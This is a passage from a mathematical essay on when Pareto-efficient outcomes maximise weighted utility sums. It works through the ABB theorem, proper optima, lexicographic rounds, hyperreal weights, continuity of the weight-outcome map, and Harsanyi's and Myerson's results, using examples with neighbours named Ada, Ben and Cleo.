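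Next, let $e$ go to zero. Because the feasible set is compact, the outcomes $u^e$ have a subsequence that converges to some feasible outcome $\bar u$. Any fixed list of positive weights becomes permitted once $e$ is small enough, so $\bar u$ has at least as high a total as $u^*$ under all positive weights. If someone had less at $\bar u$ than at $u^*$, we could put nearly all the weight on that person, and $\bar u$ would have the lower total. So nobody has less at $\bar u$. Since $u^*$ is efficient, nobody has more either, so $\bar u = u^*$.

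In the quarter disc, with $u^* = (1, 0)$, the second player always gives Ben the minimum weight. When $e$ is 0.1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the outcome is about (0.994, 0.110). The proof uses the efficiency of $u^*$ only in its last step. If we start from a merely weak Pareto optimum, such as the walled garden in the set of lotteries over the neighbours' four plans, the same construction converges to the open garden instead.

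Bitran and Magnanti replace von Neumann's theorem with a more general saddle-point result, so the feasible set must be closed and convex but need not be bounded. They also show that such a set has Pareto optima exactly when there is no direction in which we can move forever with someone gaining and nobody losing.

*Topological properties of the efficient point set* (Peleg, 1972) gives a new proof of the theorem and uses it to show that the efficient points of a closed convex set form a contractible set, meaning one that can shrink continuously to a single point within itself. We can therefore move gradually from any efficient outcome to any other through efficient outcomes only. The neighbours' three efficient plans don't have this property until lotteries fill in the outcomes between them.

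Insisting that everyone's weight be positive therefore gives up very little in terms of utility. In the quarter disc, if both weights must be at least 0.01 and sum to 1, we lose only the outcomes in which one neighbour's utility is less than about 0.01. But the theorem is about utility vectors, and two very different plans can have almost the same utility vector. The weights may also have to be very unequal. Getting within 0.001 of (1, 0) requires Ada's weight to be about a thousand times Ben's.

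### Limits that are not efficient

The converse is false, because a limit of outcomes that maximize positively weighted sums is not always Pareto optimal. Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell already knew this, and Che and colleagues illustrate it with a "tilted cone" adapted from that earlier work and from Bitran and Magnanti's.

The example needs a third neighbour, Cleo, so utilities are now listed in the order Ada, Ben, Cleo. Consider the smallest convex set containing the point $V = (0, 1, 1)$ and the arc of the unit circle from $K = (0, 1, 0)$ to, for example, (0.6, 0.8, 0). $V$ dominates $K$ because Cleo gains one unit and nobody loses. Yet $K$ is a limit of outcomes that positive weights select.

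To see this, take the point on the arc at an angle $t$ from $K$, which is $(\sin t, \cos t, 0)$, and use the weights

$$(\sin t,\ \cos t,\ 1 - \cos t).$$

The total at this point is $\sin^2 t + \cos^2 t = 1$. Every other point on the arc has a lower total, and the total at $V$ is $\cos t + (1 - \cos t) = 1$. So the arc point ties with $V$ for the highest total, and all three weights are positive as long as $t$ is positive. As $t$ goes to zero, the arc point approaches $K$.

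Moving from the arc point to $V$ would give Cleo 1 and take $\sin t$ from Ada. The arc point is efficient because Ada loses something in this move. It is also proper, but the bound on the trade-off rate has to be at least $1/\sin t$. When $t$ is 0.1, Cleo gains about ten units for each unit Ada loses, and this rate goes to infinity as $t$ shrinks to 0. At $K$, Cleo can gain without Ada losing anything.

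With only two people this can't happen, as Che and colleagues show with a short argument. Suppose a sequence of outcomes $u^k$, each selected by positive weights, converges to $u$, and scale the weights so that they sum to 1. The weights then converge along some subsequence, and $u$ maximises the sum under the limiting weights. If both limiting weights are positive, $u$ is efficient. Otherwise one is zero, say Ben's, so $u$ gives Ada the most she can have. If $u$ were inefficient, some feasible $v$ would give Ada the same as $u$ and Ben strictly more. But every $u^k$ is efficient and gives Ada no more than $v$ does, so it must give Ben at least as much as $v$ does. Ben's utility along the sequence would then exceed his utility at $u$ by at least a fixed amount, so the sequence couldn't converge to $u$. This argument fails in the tilted cone because there are two other people. The arc points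 are efficient because they favour Ada over Cleo, which doesn't force Cleo's utility up.

Now suppose, in Bitran and Magnanti's version of the cone, that the ranking ignores Cleo and compares only Ada's and Ben's utilities. Then $K$, $V$ and every point between them are efficient, because Ada has 0 and Ben has 1 at all of them. Positive weights on Ada and Ben still select only points on the arc, and these approach $K$ but never $V$. So the ABB theorem can fail when the ranking leaves out part of the outcome. Bitran and Magnanti's general theorem covers this case. It says that every efficient point is either a limit of points that positive weights select or a shift of such a limit in a direction that the ranking ignores.

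We can now line up four sets of outcomes. Let $U^{++}$ be the outcomes that strictly positive weights select, $U^P$ the Pareto optima, $\overline{U^{++}}$ the set $U^{++}$ together with its limits, and $U^+$ the welfare optima, which allow zero weights. In a compact convex feasible set,

$$U^{++} \subseteq U^P \subseteq \overline{U^{++}} \subseteq U^+.$$

The first inclusion is the basic theorem that positive weights guarantee efficiency, and the second is the ABB theorem. The last one holds because a limit of maximisers maximises the sum under the limiting weights, and these may include zeros. Each inclusion can be strict:

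| Set | An outcome that belongs to it but not to the set above |
|---|---|
| Selected by positive weights, $U^{++}$ | – |
| Pareto optima, $U^P$ | (1, 0) in the quarter disc |
| Limits of $U^{++}$ | $K$ in the tilted cone |
| Welfare optima, $U^+$ | (1, ½) in a square with sides from 0 to 1 |

In the square, positive weights select only the corner (1, 1), so a sequence of selected outcomes can approach only that corner. But (1, ½) still ties for the highest total when Ben's weight is zero.

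An outcome can be Pareto efficient even when some people's weights are zero. Che and colleagues show that in an economy where people divide up a fixed stock of goods, have concave utilities and always want more of every good, the welfare optima and the Pareto optima are the same. Suppose Ben's weight is zero at a welfare optimum, and some other allocation would make him better off at nobody's expense. Ben must hold some goods in that other allocation. If we give them all to someone with a positive weight, the weighted total exceeds its maximum, which is impossible, so no such allocation exists.

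This result fails if somebody has no use for one of the goods. Their example, restated for the neighbours, has one unit of water and one of compost. Ada's utility is the amount of water she gets. Ben's is his compost plus the square root of his water. When only Ada counts, she gets all the water, but the weighted sum is the same however the compost is divided, so Ben's utility can be anything from 0 to 1. Of these outcomes, only (1, 1), where Ben has all the compost, is efficient. No positive weights select it. If Ada's weight is 1 and Ben's is a positive $e$ up to 2, the best plan gives Ben $e^2/4$ of the water, because the first drops add so much to his utility.

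### Maximising in rounds

A planner could reach (1, 1) in two steps, first giving Ada as much as possible and then, among the plans that tie, giving Ben as much as possible. In *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (*Econometrica*, 2024), Che and colleagues prove that procedures of this kind select exactly the Pareto-efficient outcomes.

Each round uses a list of nonnegative weights and keeps only the outcomes with the highest weighted sum among those that survived the round before. Every round gives a positive weight to everyone who had one earlier and to at least one more person, so there are never more rounds than people. In the last round, everyone's weight is positive. The theorem is that in a closed convex feasible set, an outcome is a Pareto optimum if and only if it survives some sequence of such rounds.

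A survivor must be efficient. Suppose $u$ survives every round and $v$ is a Pareto improvement on it. In each round $v$ has at least as high a total as $u$, so $v$ also reaches the last round. There its total is strictly higher, so $u$ drops out, which is a contradiction.

The other direction is harder to prove. In outline, we start with an efficient $u$ and use the separation argument to find weights for the first round. If some are zero, other outcomes may tie with $u$. The tied outcomes form a convex set of lower dimension, in which $u$ is still efficient, so we can separate again inside it. The new weights may be negative for people who already had a positive weight. Che and colleagues solve this by adding a large multiple of the earlier weights to the new ones, which makes those negative weights positive. This doesn't change which tied outcome is best, because they all have the same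 total under the earlier weights. People whose weight was zero can't get negative weights if we first enlarge the feasible set with every vector that is worse than a feasible one. The procedure ends because the dimension falls in each round.

With two people, we can read the rounds as one person choosing first and the other choosing from what is left. Economists call this a serial dictatorship, and institutions use versions of it to assign school places and housing. At Columbia University, according to the *Econometrica* paper, groups of students take turns choosing a suite and then presumably settle among themselves who gets which room. But the general theorem also covers cases that can't be described as people or groups taking turns. Che and colleagues give an example with three people in which the first round counts persons 1 and 2 equally, and the second can use weights of 2, 1 and 1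 to select a particular outcome. Second-round weights that counted only person 3 would not select it. So people who counted in an earlier round may still have to count in a later one, and their relative weights may have to change.

It is also possible to fold the rounds into a single formula. If $w^1, \dots, w^T$ are the weights that lead to $u$, then $u$ maximises

$$W(v) = \min_t \sum_i w^t_i (v_i - u_i),$$

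and every other maximiser is efficient as well. This resembles the smallest-gain formula, except that it takes the minimum over rounds instead of over people. It is of little use for finding an outcome, because we need to know $u$ before we can write the formula down. Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Supplement to “‘Near’ Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima”*, consider such formulas further from utilitarianism than the rounds are, because they know of no natural axioms behind them. They also describe a version in which people bargain in each round, with growing groups at the table, and every efficient outcome is the result of some such series of negotiations.

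### Infinitely small weights

The rounds are equivalent to a single weighted sum if we allow weights that aren't real numbers. The *hyperreal numbers* extend the real numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. They include a number $\varepsilon$ that is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, and the usual rules of arithmetic still apply.

If Ada has a weight of 1 in the quarter disc and Ben has an infinitely small positive weight $\varepsilon$, the total at (1, 0) is 1. Moving to any other point on the arc subtracts a positive real amount for Ada and adds only $\varepsilon$ times a real number for Ben, which is smaller. So (1, 0) has the highest total, which it would not have with any positive real weight for Ben.

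We translate rounds into weights by taking the first round's weights and adding $\varepsilon$ times the second round's, $\varepsilon^2$ times the third round's, and so on. The *Econometrica* paper calls weights of this form simple, and maximising a sum with simple weights selects exactly the Pareto optima.

Rankings that use infinitely small weights violate only one of d'Aspremont and Gevers's three conditions for ranking by a weighted sum, continuity, which concerns small changes in utility. For example, if Ben's weight is $\varepsilon$, then (1, 1) ranks above (1, 0), but taking any positive real amount from Ada in the first outcome reverses the ranking.

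The paper therefore replaces continuity with a weaker condition. If $u$ ranks above $v$, there must be at least one person whose utility at $u$ can change slightly without reversing the ranking. The example meets this condition, because a small change to Ben's utility leaves (1, 1) ahead of (1, 0). With this weak continuity, the three conditions describe exactly the rankings that come from rounds, or equivalently from simple weights.

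Some infinitely small differences in weight violate weak continuity. Suppose Ada's weight is 1 and Ben's is $1 + \varepsilon$, so that the two count equally except that Ben wins ties. Then (0, 1) ranks above (1, 0), but the slightest reduction in either person's utility at (0, 1) reverses this. If we drop continuity and keep the other two conditions, we get all the rankings that positive hyperreal weights can produce, including this one. These rankings also select only Pareto optima, but the paper shows that the simple weights already reach all of them.

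This removes one objection to utilitarianism, that efficiency and weighted sums match only approximately. But someone whose weight is infinitely small compared with Ada's affects a choice only when everything that matters more is exactly tied. Exact ties are rare outside of examples, so that person would have no influence on most choices, and few utilitarians would recognise this as their view. The ABB theorem gives a better account of what a utilitarian with positive weights has to miss, namely outcomes that they can approximate anyway and would refuse to stop at.

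Improper optima aren't necessarily unfair. At (1, 0) in the quarter disc, Ben has nothing, and refusing him a gain that would barely lower Ada's utility looks harsh. But in the example with water and compost, Ben has all the compost at the improper optimum, and his utility is half of the most he could get. Properness restricts the rate at which people could trade utility from where they are, not how well off they are. Someone who thinks that Ada has a right to the water could accept (1, 1) without being indifferent to Ben.

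### Finitely many plans and infinitely many people

If the feasible set is a polyhedron, a convex set with finitely many flat sides, every efficient outcome maximises some sum with positive weights. This covers every case in which people draw lots over a finite list of plans, so each efficient lottery over the neighbours' original four plans maximises a sum with positive weights for both of them. Che and colleagues note a quick proof from the ABB theorem. The outcomes that a given list of positive weights selects form a whole face of the polyhedron, such as a corner, an edge or a side. There are finitely many faces and each contains its own limits, so the set of all selected outcomes also contains its limits. By the ABB theorem, every Pareto optimum is one of those limits, so positive weights select it. The same result holds when the options form a polyhedron and people's utilities are concave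 and made of finitely many linear pieces.

This helps less in practice than it may appear to, because although a finite problem always has a bound on its trade-off rates, the bound can be enormous. If ten straight sides of equal length replace the arc of the quarter disc, positive weights can select (1, 0), but only if Ada's weight is at least 12.7 times Ben's. With a hundred sides, her weight has to be at least 127 times his.

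The supplement to the *Econometrica* paper also gives an exact test for when positive weights are enough. The test enlarges the feasible set by adding every vector that is worse than a feasible one. Positive weights reach every Pareto optimum exactly when, for each optimum, some weighted sum is maximised over the enlarged set at that optimum and only at Pareto optima. The point (1, 0) in the quarter disc fails, because only a weight of zero for Ben selects it from the enlarged set, and that weight also selects inefficient vectors such as (1, –1). The tilted cone passes, so positive weights reach every efficient outcome there, even though they also approach the inefficient $K$.

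By the second welfare theorem in economics, an efficient allocation of goods can be a market equilibrium at suitable prices, which play much the same role for goods as weights do for utilities. The usual proofs assume that everyone owns some of every good. Kenneth Arrow realized during a talk about housing that such assumptions are unrealistic, because most people consume nothing of most goods. Che and colleagues use their polyhedral result to prove, without this assumption, that strictly positive prices exist as long as utilities are concave with finitely many linear pieces and, whenever some of a good is left over, at least one person wants more of it.

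The results so far assume a finite number of people. With infinitely many, as when we count all future generations, the ABB theorem still holds for compact convex sets, but compactness is then very restrictive. Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024), in *ABB theorems*, show that the theorem can fail under a looser condition called weak compactness. Their utility vectors are infinite sequences whose squares have a finite sum. If person 1 gives up an amount $a$, each of the others can have up to $\sqrt{a}$. The outcome where everyone has zero is efficient, since nobody can gain unless person 1 loses. As with the quarter disc, no positive weights select it, because $\sqrt{a}/a$ grows without bound as $a$ shrinks. With finitely many people, we could approach the zero outcome by letting person 1 give up less and less while all the others take their full $\sqrt{a}$. With infinitely many,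 the squares of those gains would have an infinite sum, so no feasible outcome gives everyone the full amount, and someone could always have more without anyone losing. As a result, there are no other efficient outcomes within a distance of 1 of the zero outcome, so no sequence of them can approach it. The theorem does hold for weakly compact sets if some list of weights gives every improvement a value of at least a fixed fraction of its size. That is impossible for these sequences, because the weights themselves must shrink towards zero. *Existence and Density Theorems of Henig Global Proper Efficient Points* (2024) contains approximation theorems for weakly compact sets that use Henig's notion of properness. Nobody has yet extended the characterisation by rounds in the *Econometrica* paper to infinitely many people, and its proof relies on the number of dimensions being finite.

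## How close the match between weights and outcomes comes to one-to-one

In a convex feasible set, every efficient outcome has the highest weighted total under some weights. But the same outcome may come out highest under several weightings, and several outcomes may tie under a single weighting. To see how often this happens, we can scale the weights to sum to 1, so that each set of ratios appears only once, and map each weighting to the outcomes with the highest total under it.

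### A frontier with corners

Suppose Ada and Ben can draw lots among four plans, worth (0, 10), (6, 8), (9, 4) and (10, 0) to them respectively. The frontier is then three straight edges between neighbouring plans. Along the edge from (6, 8) to (9, 4), Ada gains 3 while Ben loses 4, so every point has the same weighted total if Ada's weight is 4/3 of Ben's. The same calculation gives a ratio of 1/3 for the first edge and 4 for the last. Between one of these ratios and the next, a single corner has the highest total.

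| Best outcome | Ada's weight divided by Ben's | Ada's weight when the two sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 0.25 |
| (6, 8) | 1/3 to 4/3 | 0.25 to 0.571 |
| (9, 4) | 4/3 to 4 | 0.571 to 0.8 |
| (10, 0) | 4 or more | 0.8 to 1 |

Someone who counts the neighbours equally and someone who counts Ben twice as much as Ada would both choose (6, 8). But if Ada's weight is exactly 4/3 of Ben's, the weights don't determine a single choice, because (6, 8) and (9, 4) tie. Every lottery between them ties too, such as the coin toss that gives expected utilities of 7.5 and 6.

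No outcome on this frontier matches one-to-one with a weighting. Each corner maximizes the weighted sum under a range of weightings. Every other efficient outcome maximizes it under only one, and all the outcomes on the same edge maximize it under that same weighting.

Ties are rare if we count weightings. Here only three weightings produce one, so a weighting picked at random would almost certainly have a single best outcome. *Generic identifiability and second-order sufficiency in tame convex optimization* (2009) proves that this holds for every compact convex set. The proof looks at how the highest attainable total depends on the weights. If Ada's weight is $a$ and Ben's is $1-a$, the highest total in the example is the largest of

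$$10 - 10a, \quad 8 - 2a, \quad 4 + 5a, \quad 10a.$$

The graph of this function is straight except at the three ties, where it bends upward. In general, the highest total is a convex function of the weights, and the best outcome is unique exactly where this function is differentiable. A convex function is differentiable almost everywhere, so almost every weighting has a unique best outcome.

Only four of the outcomes on the frontier, however, the corners, can have the highest weighted sum on their own, and all the others can at best tie for it.

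### Conditions for a one-to-one match

Two features of the frontier cause these failures. A *flat stretch* is a line segment of outcomes that all have the highest total under the same positive weights. A *kink* is an outcome that has the highest total under more than one list of positive weights, like the corner at (6, 8). If a compact convex feasible set has neither, the map from lists of positive weights to the outcomes they select is one-to-one and continuous in both directions. Even then, no list of positive weights selects the improper optima, such as the two ends of the quarter disc.

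If the frontier has no flat stretches, each positive weighting has only one best outcome, because if two outcomes tied, the whole segment between them would tie too and form a flat stretch. This uniqueness also makes the map from weightings to best outcomes continuous. Suppose a sequence of weightings approaches $w$. Since the feasible set is compact, their best outcomes have at least one limit point, and every limit point is a best outcome under $w$. Since $w$ has only one best outcome, the sequence of outcomes converges to it.

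Without kinks, no outcome has the highest total under two different positive weightings. To show that the weights also vary continuously with the outcome, suppose a sequence of selected outcomes approaches a selected outcome $u$, but their weights approach some $w'$ different from $u$'s own weights $w$. Then $u$ has the highest total under both $w$ and $w'$, and so also under their average. This average is positive for everyone because $w$ is, so $u$ has a second list of positive weights. That makes $u$ a kink, which contradicts the assumption.

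### Dimension and shape

The weights for $n$ people sum to 1, so $n-1$ of them determine the last. The frontier also has at most $n-1$ dimensions. If two efficient outcomes give the first $n-1$ people the same utilities, they must also give the last person the same utility, or one would be a Pareto improvement on the other. The frontier is therefore at most a curve for two people and a surface for three. When the frontier has no kinks or flat stretches, the continuous match between weights and outcomes guarantees that it has the full $n-1$ dimensions.

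The frontier may have fewer dimensions than the set of weightings. If Cleo's utility equals Ada's under every plan, only the sum of their weights matters. The weightings for the three neighbours still fill a triangle, but the frontier is at most a curve. A short list of plans has a similar effect in a large group. If a million people can draw lots over 50 plans, the weightings have 999,999 dimensions and the frontier has at most 49. Almost every weighting then selects one of the 50 plans outright, so a huge number of weightings must select the same plan.

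Peleg proves that the efficient points of a closed convex set form a contractible set, so the frontier is in one piece and has no holes. Its dimension alone would not guarantee this. He also proves that if the efficient set is closed, it is a *retract* of a closed convex set, meaning that some continuous map takes the convex set onto the efficient set and leaves every efficient point where it is. With three or more people, the efficient set is not always closed. In the tilted cone, for example, a sequence of efficient outcomes approaches an inefficient one.

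Bitran and Magnanti prove that the frontier and the part of it that positive weights select are both connected, meaning that neither splits into separate pieces. Connectedness is a weaker property than contractibility, but their proof shows what happens as the weights change. If the selected outcomes fell into two separate pieces, gradually changing the weights from ones that select an outcome in the first piece to ones that select an outcome in the second would make the best outcomes switch pieces at some stage. They would have to switch all at once, because the outcomes tied for best at any stage form a convex set and so lie in the same piece. But a small enough change in the weights leads only to outcomes close to ones that were already best or tied for best, so the switch can't happen. In the example with four plans, the best outcome moves from (6, 8) to (9, 4) when the ratio passes 4/3,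 and at exactly 4/3 all the outcomes on the edge between them are tied for best.

This argument can fail if the set of tied outcomes is unbounded. Bitran and Magnanti give an example with an unbounded feasible set and a ranking that gives one coordinate no weight, where the selected outcomes fall into two separate pieces.

### From weights to plans

So far the map has led to utility vectors. Hamada, Hayano and colleagues (2019), in *Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems*, study the map from weights to the plans themselves. Each person has a cost $f_i(x)$ that depends on the plan $x$, and lower costs are better. They assume that every cost is *strongly convex*, which means that it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola. In symbols, there is a positive number $\alpha$ such that

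$$f_i(tx + (1-t)y) \le t f_i(x) + (1-t) f_i(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\, t(1-t)\,\|x-y\|^2$$

for all plans $x$ and $y$ and every $t$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are choosing where to dig a well on a plain. They live at the points $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and each person's utility is minus the squared distance from home to the well. The best site under weights $w$ is then $w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + w_3p_3$, the weighted average of the three homes. The efficient sites fill the triangle between the homes. If the homes aren't all on one line, each site in the triangle is best under exactly one weighting.

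If we use plain distances instead of squared ones, nobody's ranking of the sites changes, so the same sites are efficient. But weights and sites may no longer match one-to-one. With only Ada and Ben, the best site is the home of whoever has the larger weight, however small the difference, and if the weights are equal, all sites between the two homes tie. As with the square roots in the water example, the change affects which gambles the neighbours would accept. Each prefers a well halfway between the homes to a coin toss over whose home gets it when distances are squared, but is indifferent when they are not.

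For strongly convex costs and an unrestricted space of plans, Hamada and colleagues prove that the map from weightings, including those with zeros, to efficient plans is continuous and reaches every efficient plan. Each weighting has only one best plan, so there is no counterpart to the walled garden. Their proof requires costs that are twice differentiable. *Simpliciality of strongly convex problems* (2019) assumes only one derivative, and Mizota, Hamada and Ichiki (2021), in *All unconstrained strongly convex problems are weakly simplicial*, assume none. Mizota and colleagues use their result to speed up the search for good settings in the elastic net, a statistical method that minimises a weighted sum of prediction error and two penalties on large coefficients. Because the fitted model changes continuously with the weights, they can train a limited number of models and approximate the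 rest.

The match need not be one-to-one, though. When the costs are differentiable, the best plan is where the weighted gradients cancel out, so that $\sum_i w_i \nabla f_i(x) = 0$. Hamada and colleagues show that each efficient plan has its own weighting if, at every efficient plan, this equation determines the weights up to scale. They also give an example with three people where it does not. The costs are

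$$\begin{aligned} f_1 &= x^2 + y^2 + z^2, \\ f_2 &= x + y + x^2 + y^2 + z^2, \\ f_3 &= -(x+y) + x^2 + 2y^2 + z^2. \end{aligned}$$

At the origin, the first person is as well off as possible, and the other two people want to move in exactly opposite directions. If those two have equal weights, their preferences cancel out, and the origin is the best plan whatever the first person's weight is. A whole line of weightings therefore leads to the same plan. The efficient plans form two regions that touch only at the origin.

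A small change to the costs often removes this kind of coincidence. Here, adding $\varepsilon z$ to the first cost, for any nonzero $\varepsilon$, makes the match one-to-one. Hamada and colleagues prove that almost every linear change to the costs, however small, does the same if the plans have at least as many dimensions as there are people, and more than $2m - 4$ dimensions for $m$ people. For ten people, that means at least 17 dimensions. The result can fail without the second condition, since they construct a case with four people and four dimensions in which no sufficiently small change makes the match one-to-one.

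The repaired match is only technically one-to-one. When the second and third persons have equal weights, the best plan is now at $z = -\varepsilon w_1/2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, raising the first person's weight from 0 to 1 moves the plan by only 0.0005.

### How far the outcome moves

In practice, the distances matter more than whether the match is exactly one-to-one. Let $u$ have the highest total under $w$, and let $v$ have the highest total under $w'$. Then $u$ does at least as well as $v$ under $w$, and $v$ does at least as well as $u$ under $w'$. Adding the two inequalities gives

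$$\sum_i (w_i - w'_i)(u_i - v_i) \ge 0.$$

If we raise one person's weight and leave the others unchanged, that person's utility can't fall. This is true of any feasible set, convex or not, but it doesn't limit how far the outcome moves.

Curvature provides a limit. Scale each list of weights so that its squares sum to 1, and suppose the feasible set is an intersection of balls of radius $R$. A small $R$ means that the boundary is strongly curved everywhere. The set then fits inside a ball of radius $R$ that touches it at $u$ and has its centre at $u - Rw$. Since $v$ lies inside this ball,

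$$\|v - u + Rw\|^2 \le R^2, \quad\text{so}\quad \|u - v\|^2 \le 2R \sum_i w_i (u_i - v_i).$$

The ball that touches the set at $v$ gives the same inequality with $w'$ in place of $w$ and the roles of $u$ and $v$ exchanged. Averaging the two, we get

$$\|u - v\|^2 \le R \sum_i (w_i - w'_i)(u_i - v_i) \le R\,\|w - w'\|\,\|u - v\|,$$

and therefore $\|u - v\| \le R\,\|w - w'\|$. The outcome moves at most $R$ times as far as the weights. *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games* (2018) contains this result in a form that allows weights of any length.

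For two people and a smooth frontier, the weights can be drawn as an arrow at right angles to the frontier at the chosen outcome. If the arrow turns through a small angle $\theta$, in radians, the outcome moves a distance of about $R\theta$, where $R$ is now the radius of the circle that best fits the frontier at that point. In the extreme cases, the radius is zero at a kink, so the outcome stays put, and infinite on a flat stretch, so the outcome jumps.

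A frontier without flat stretches or sharp corners can still come very close to having them. Suppose we replace the straight edge between (6, 8) and (9, 4) with an arc of radius 100, which bulges outward by only about 0.03. The arc has no flat stretch, so the outcome moves along it continuously as the weights change. But the outcome covers the whole arc as Ada's weight rises from about 1.27 to 1.41 times Ben's, so an increase of about 11% in the ratio raises Ada's utility from 6 to 9 and cuts Ben's from 8 to 4. If we instead round off the corner at (6, 8) with an arc of radius 0.01, every ratio of Ada's weight to Ben's between 1/3 and 4/3 gets its own outcome, but all of these outcomes lie within about 0.006 of one another.

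Mizota and colleagues derive a similar bound for plans. If $x$ and $x'$ are the best plans under two weightings that each sum to 1, then

$$\|x - x'\| \le \sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha} \sum_i |w_i - w'_i|},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest of the costs' curvature constants and $K$ is the most that any one person's cost varies among the efficient plans. Quadrupling the curvature while $K$ stays the same halves the bound. The bound can be very loose for small changes, because the square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself. If Ada and Ben live a kilometre apart and their costs are squared distances, shifting 0.01 of the weight from one to the other moves the well by 10 metres, while the bound allows 100. We can tighten it if nobody's cost changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. The same proof then limits the move to $L/\alpha$ times the total change in the weights,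 which is 20 metres here.

### What an outcome reveals about the weights

The match is nearly one-to-one in the sense that almost every weighting has a single best outcome, and small changes to the feasible set can often remove the exceptions. But an outcome doesn't always determine the weights. If Ada and Ben choose (6, 8) from the original four plans, the ratio of the weights could be anywhere from 1/3 to 4/3. If they choose a lottery worth (7.5, 6), the ratio must be exactly 4/3, but we couldn't have predicted their choice of lottery from that ratio.

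We also can't infer much about how far two people disagree about outcomes from how far they disagree about weights. Two people whose weight ratios differ by a factor of almost four can both favour (6, 8). On the frontier with the shallow arc, a difference of about 11% can lead them to want very different outcomes.

The match also holds for only one feasible set at a time. Suppose a fifth plan worth (8, 7) becomes available. The plan (6, 8) is still efficient, but with equal weights the new plan beats it by 15 to 14. The range of weight ratios that select (6, 8) shrinks from between 1/3 and 4/3 to between 1/3 and 1/2.

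## Fixed weights for every choice: Harsanyi's theorem

Someone who always chooses efficiently may need different weights for different choices, and then no single weighted sum describes all their choices. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, the weights have to stay the same.

### Efficient choices with changing weights

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule that picks the outcome with the highest product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose Ada and Ben would each have a utility of zero without an agreement. If their utilities can sum to at most 10, the rule gives each of them 5. If instead twice Ada's utility plus Ben's can be at most 10, it gives Ada 2.5 and Ben 5.

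Both outcomes are efficient, and each lies on a straight frontier, where only one ratio of weights makes it maximize the weighted sum. Ada and Ben need equal weights when their utilities can sum to at most 10, but Ada needs twice Ben's weight when her utility counts double towards the limit.

Now suppose a fair coin decides which of these problems they will face.

| Rule | If utilities sum to at most 10 | If Ada's utility counts double | Expected utilities |
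|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining after the toss | (5, 5) | (2.5, 5) | (3.75, 5) |
| Fixed weights, Ada's 1.5 times Ben's | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 5) |
| Fixed equal weights, with (8, 2) chosen from a tie | (8, 2) | (0, 10) | (4, 6) |

Any fixed ratio of Ada's weight to Ben's between 1 and 2 gives the middle row. Ada gets everything when each unit of utility for her takes one from Ben, and Ben gets everything when it takes two. Ada's expected utility is 1.25 higher than under Nash bargaining, and Ben's is the same. With equal weights, all the efficient outcomes of the first problem tie, and choosing (8, 2) there gives both neighbours higher expected utility than Nash bargaining does.

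This is a general result. Let $p_k$ be the positive probability of problem $k$, and let $u^k$ be the outcome that a rule picks in it. Under weights $w$, the rule's expected total is

$$\sum_k p_k \sum_i w_i u^k_i.$$

The expected weighted sum is as high as possible exactly when each $u^k$ has the highest weighted sum in its own problem. If each problem has a convex feasible set, the expected utilities that all possible rules can achieve also form a convex set. The separation argument then gives welfare weights for any rule whose expected utilities are efficient, and the same weights must fit every choice the rule makes. A rule that needs different weights in different problems is therefore inefficient, because some other rule would give at least one person more expected utility without giving anyone less.

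A rule without fixed weights can still pass this test if its choices lie at corners of the frontier, because each corner maximizes the weighted sum for a range of weights, and these ranges may overlap. In the coin example, each choice fits only one ratio of weights, 1 in one problem and 2 in the other, so no single ratio fits both.

### The dispute over the fungibility theorem

*A fungibility theorem*, the LessWrong post discussed earlier, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that people should maximise a weighted sum of their own values. It restates a result Stuart Armstrong had posted before. The result applies to someone who cares about several things, such as their own welfare, their family's and the survival of civilisation, and can measure each but hasn't decided how much of one to trade for another. They choose a policy for the rest of their life, which specifies what to do after every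 possible sequence of observations. Since they can also choose at random between policies, any efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of their values. If their present policy isn't efficient, another would serve some of their values better and none worse. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide this reason to change policy, because it only describes people who already satisfy its axioms.

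Commenters objected that a decision procedure can be efficient for every feasible set and still need different weights for different sets, as Nash bargaining does. Someone replied that if we have a prior, a probability for each feasible set that might come up, we can compare whole procedures by their expected utilities. This is the comparison in the coin argument, where Nash bargaining after the toss is inefficient in expected utility.

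The objector answered that the neighbours could apply Nash bargaining once, before the toss, to choose a plan for both problems. They would pick a plan with expected utilities of 5 and 5, which is Pareto efficient. But the weights for which the chosen plan maximizes the weighted sum still depend on the prior. If the problem in which utilities sum to at most 10 has a probability below 1/3, Ada's weight must be twice Ben's. If the probability is above 1/2, their weights must be equal. Efficiency therefore requires fixed weights across all the choices that one prior covers, but the weights can differ between priors.

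One commenter also asked what the weights would add if people wanted an AI to carry out a bargain. They could compute the Pareto frontier, find the Nash bargaining solution, derive the weights from the frontier's slope there and build an AI that maximises the weighted sum, but the AI would only recompute the solution they already had. Programming the bargaining rule directly would be simpler. This objection seems right for a single decision.

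Another example in the discussion shows how new options can change the weights. Two people are buying a joint lottery ticket for an exotic pet. Compared with buying nothing, one of them gains 0.025 from the ticket they prefer and 0.005 from the other, while their partner gains 0.24 and 0.86. The products of their gains are 0.0060 and 0.0043, so Nash bargaining selects the first ticket, although the second would give the partner far more. The person who hardly cares has the stronger position because they lose so little if there is no deal. If a ticket for an ibis goes on sale and this person badly wants one, they lose that advantage.

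### Deciding before or after the uncertainty

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that weighted sums are the only efficient rules for which this kind of timing makes no difference. Let $F$ be a rule that assigns an outcome to every convex feasible set in some family. Suppose the group will face the set $S$ with probability $p$ and the set $T$ otherwise. The rule is linear if

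$$F(pS + (1-p)T) = pF(S) + (1-p)F(T),$$

where $pS + (1-p)T$ contains the expected utilities of every plan that names one outcome from $S$ and one from $T$. The left side is the result of planning ahead, and the right side is the average result of waiting. If a rule is linear and always selects Pareto optima, there is one list of weights whose sum it maximises in every problem.

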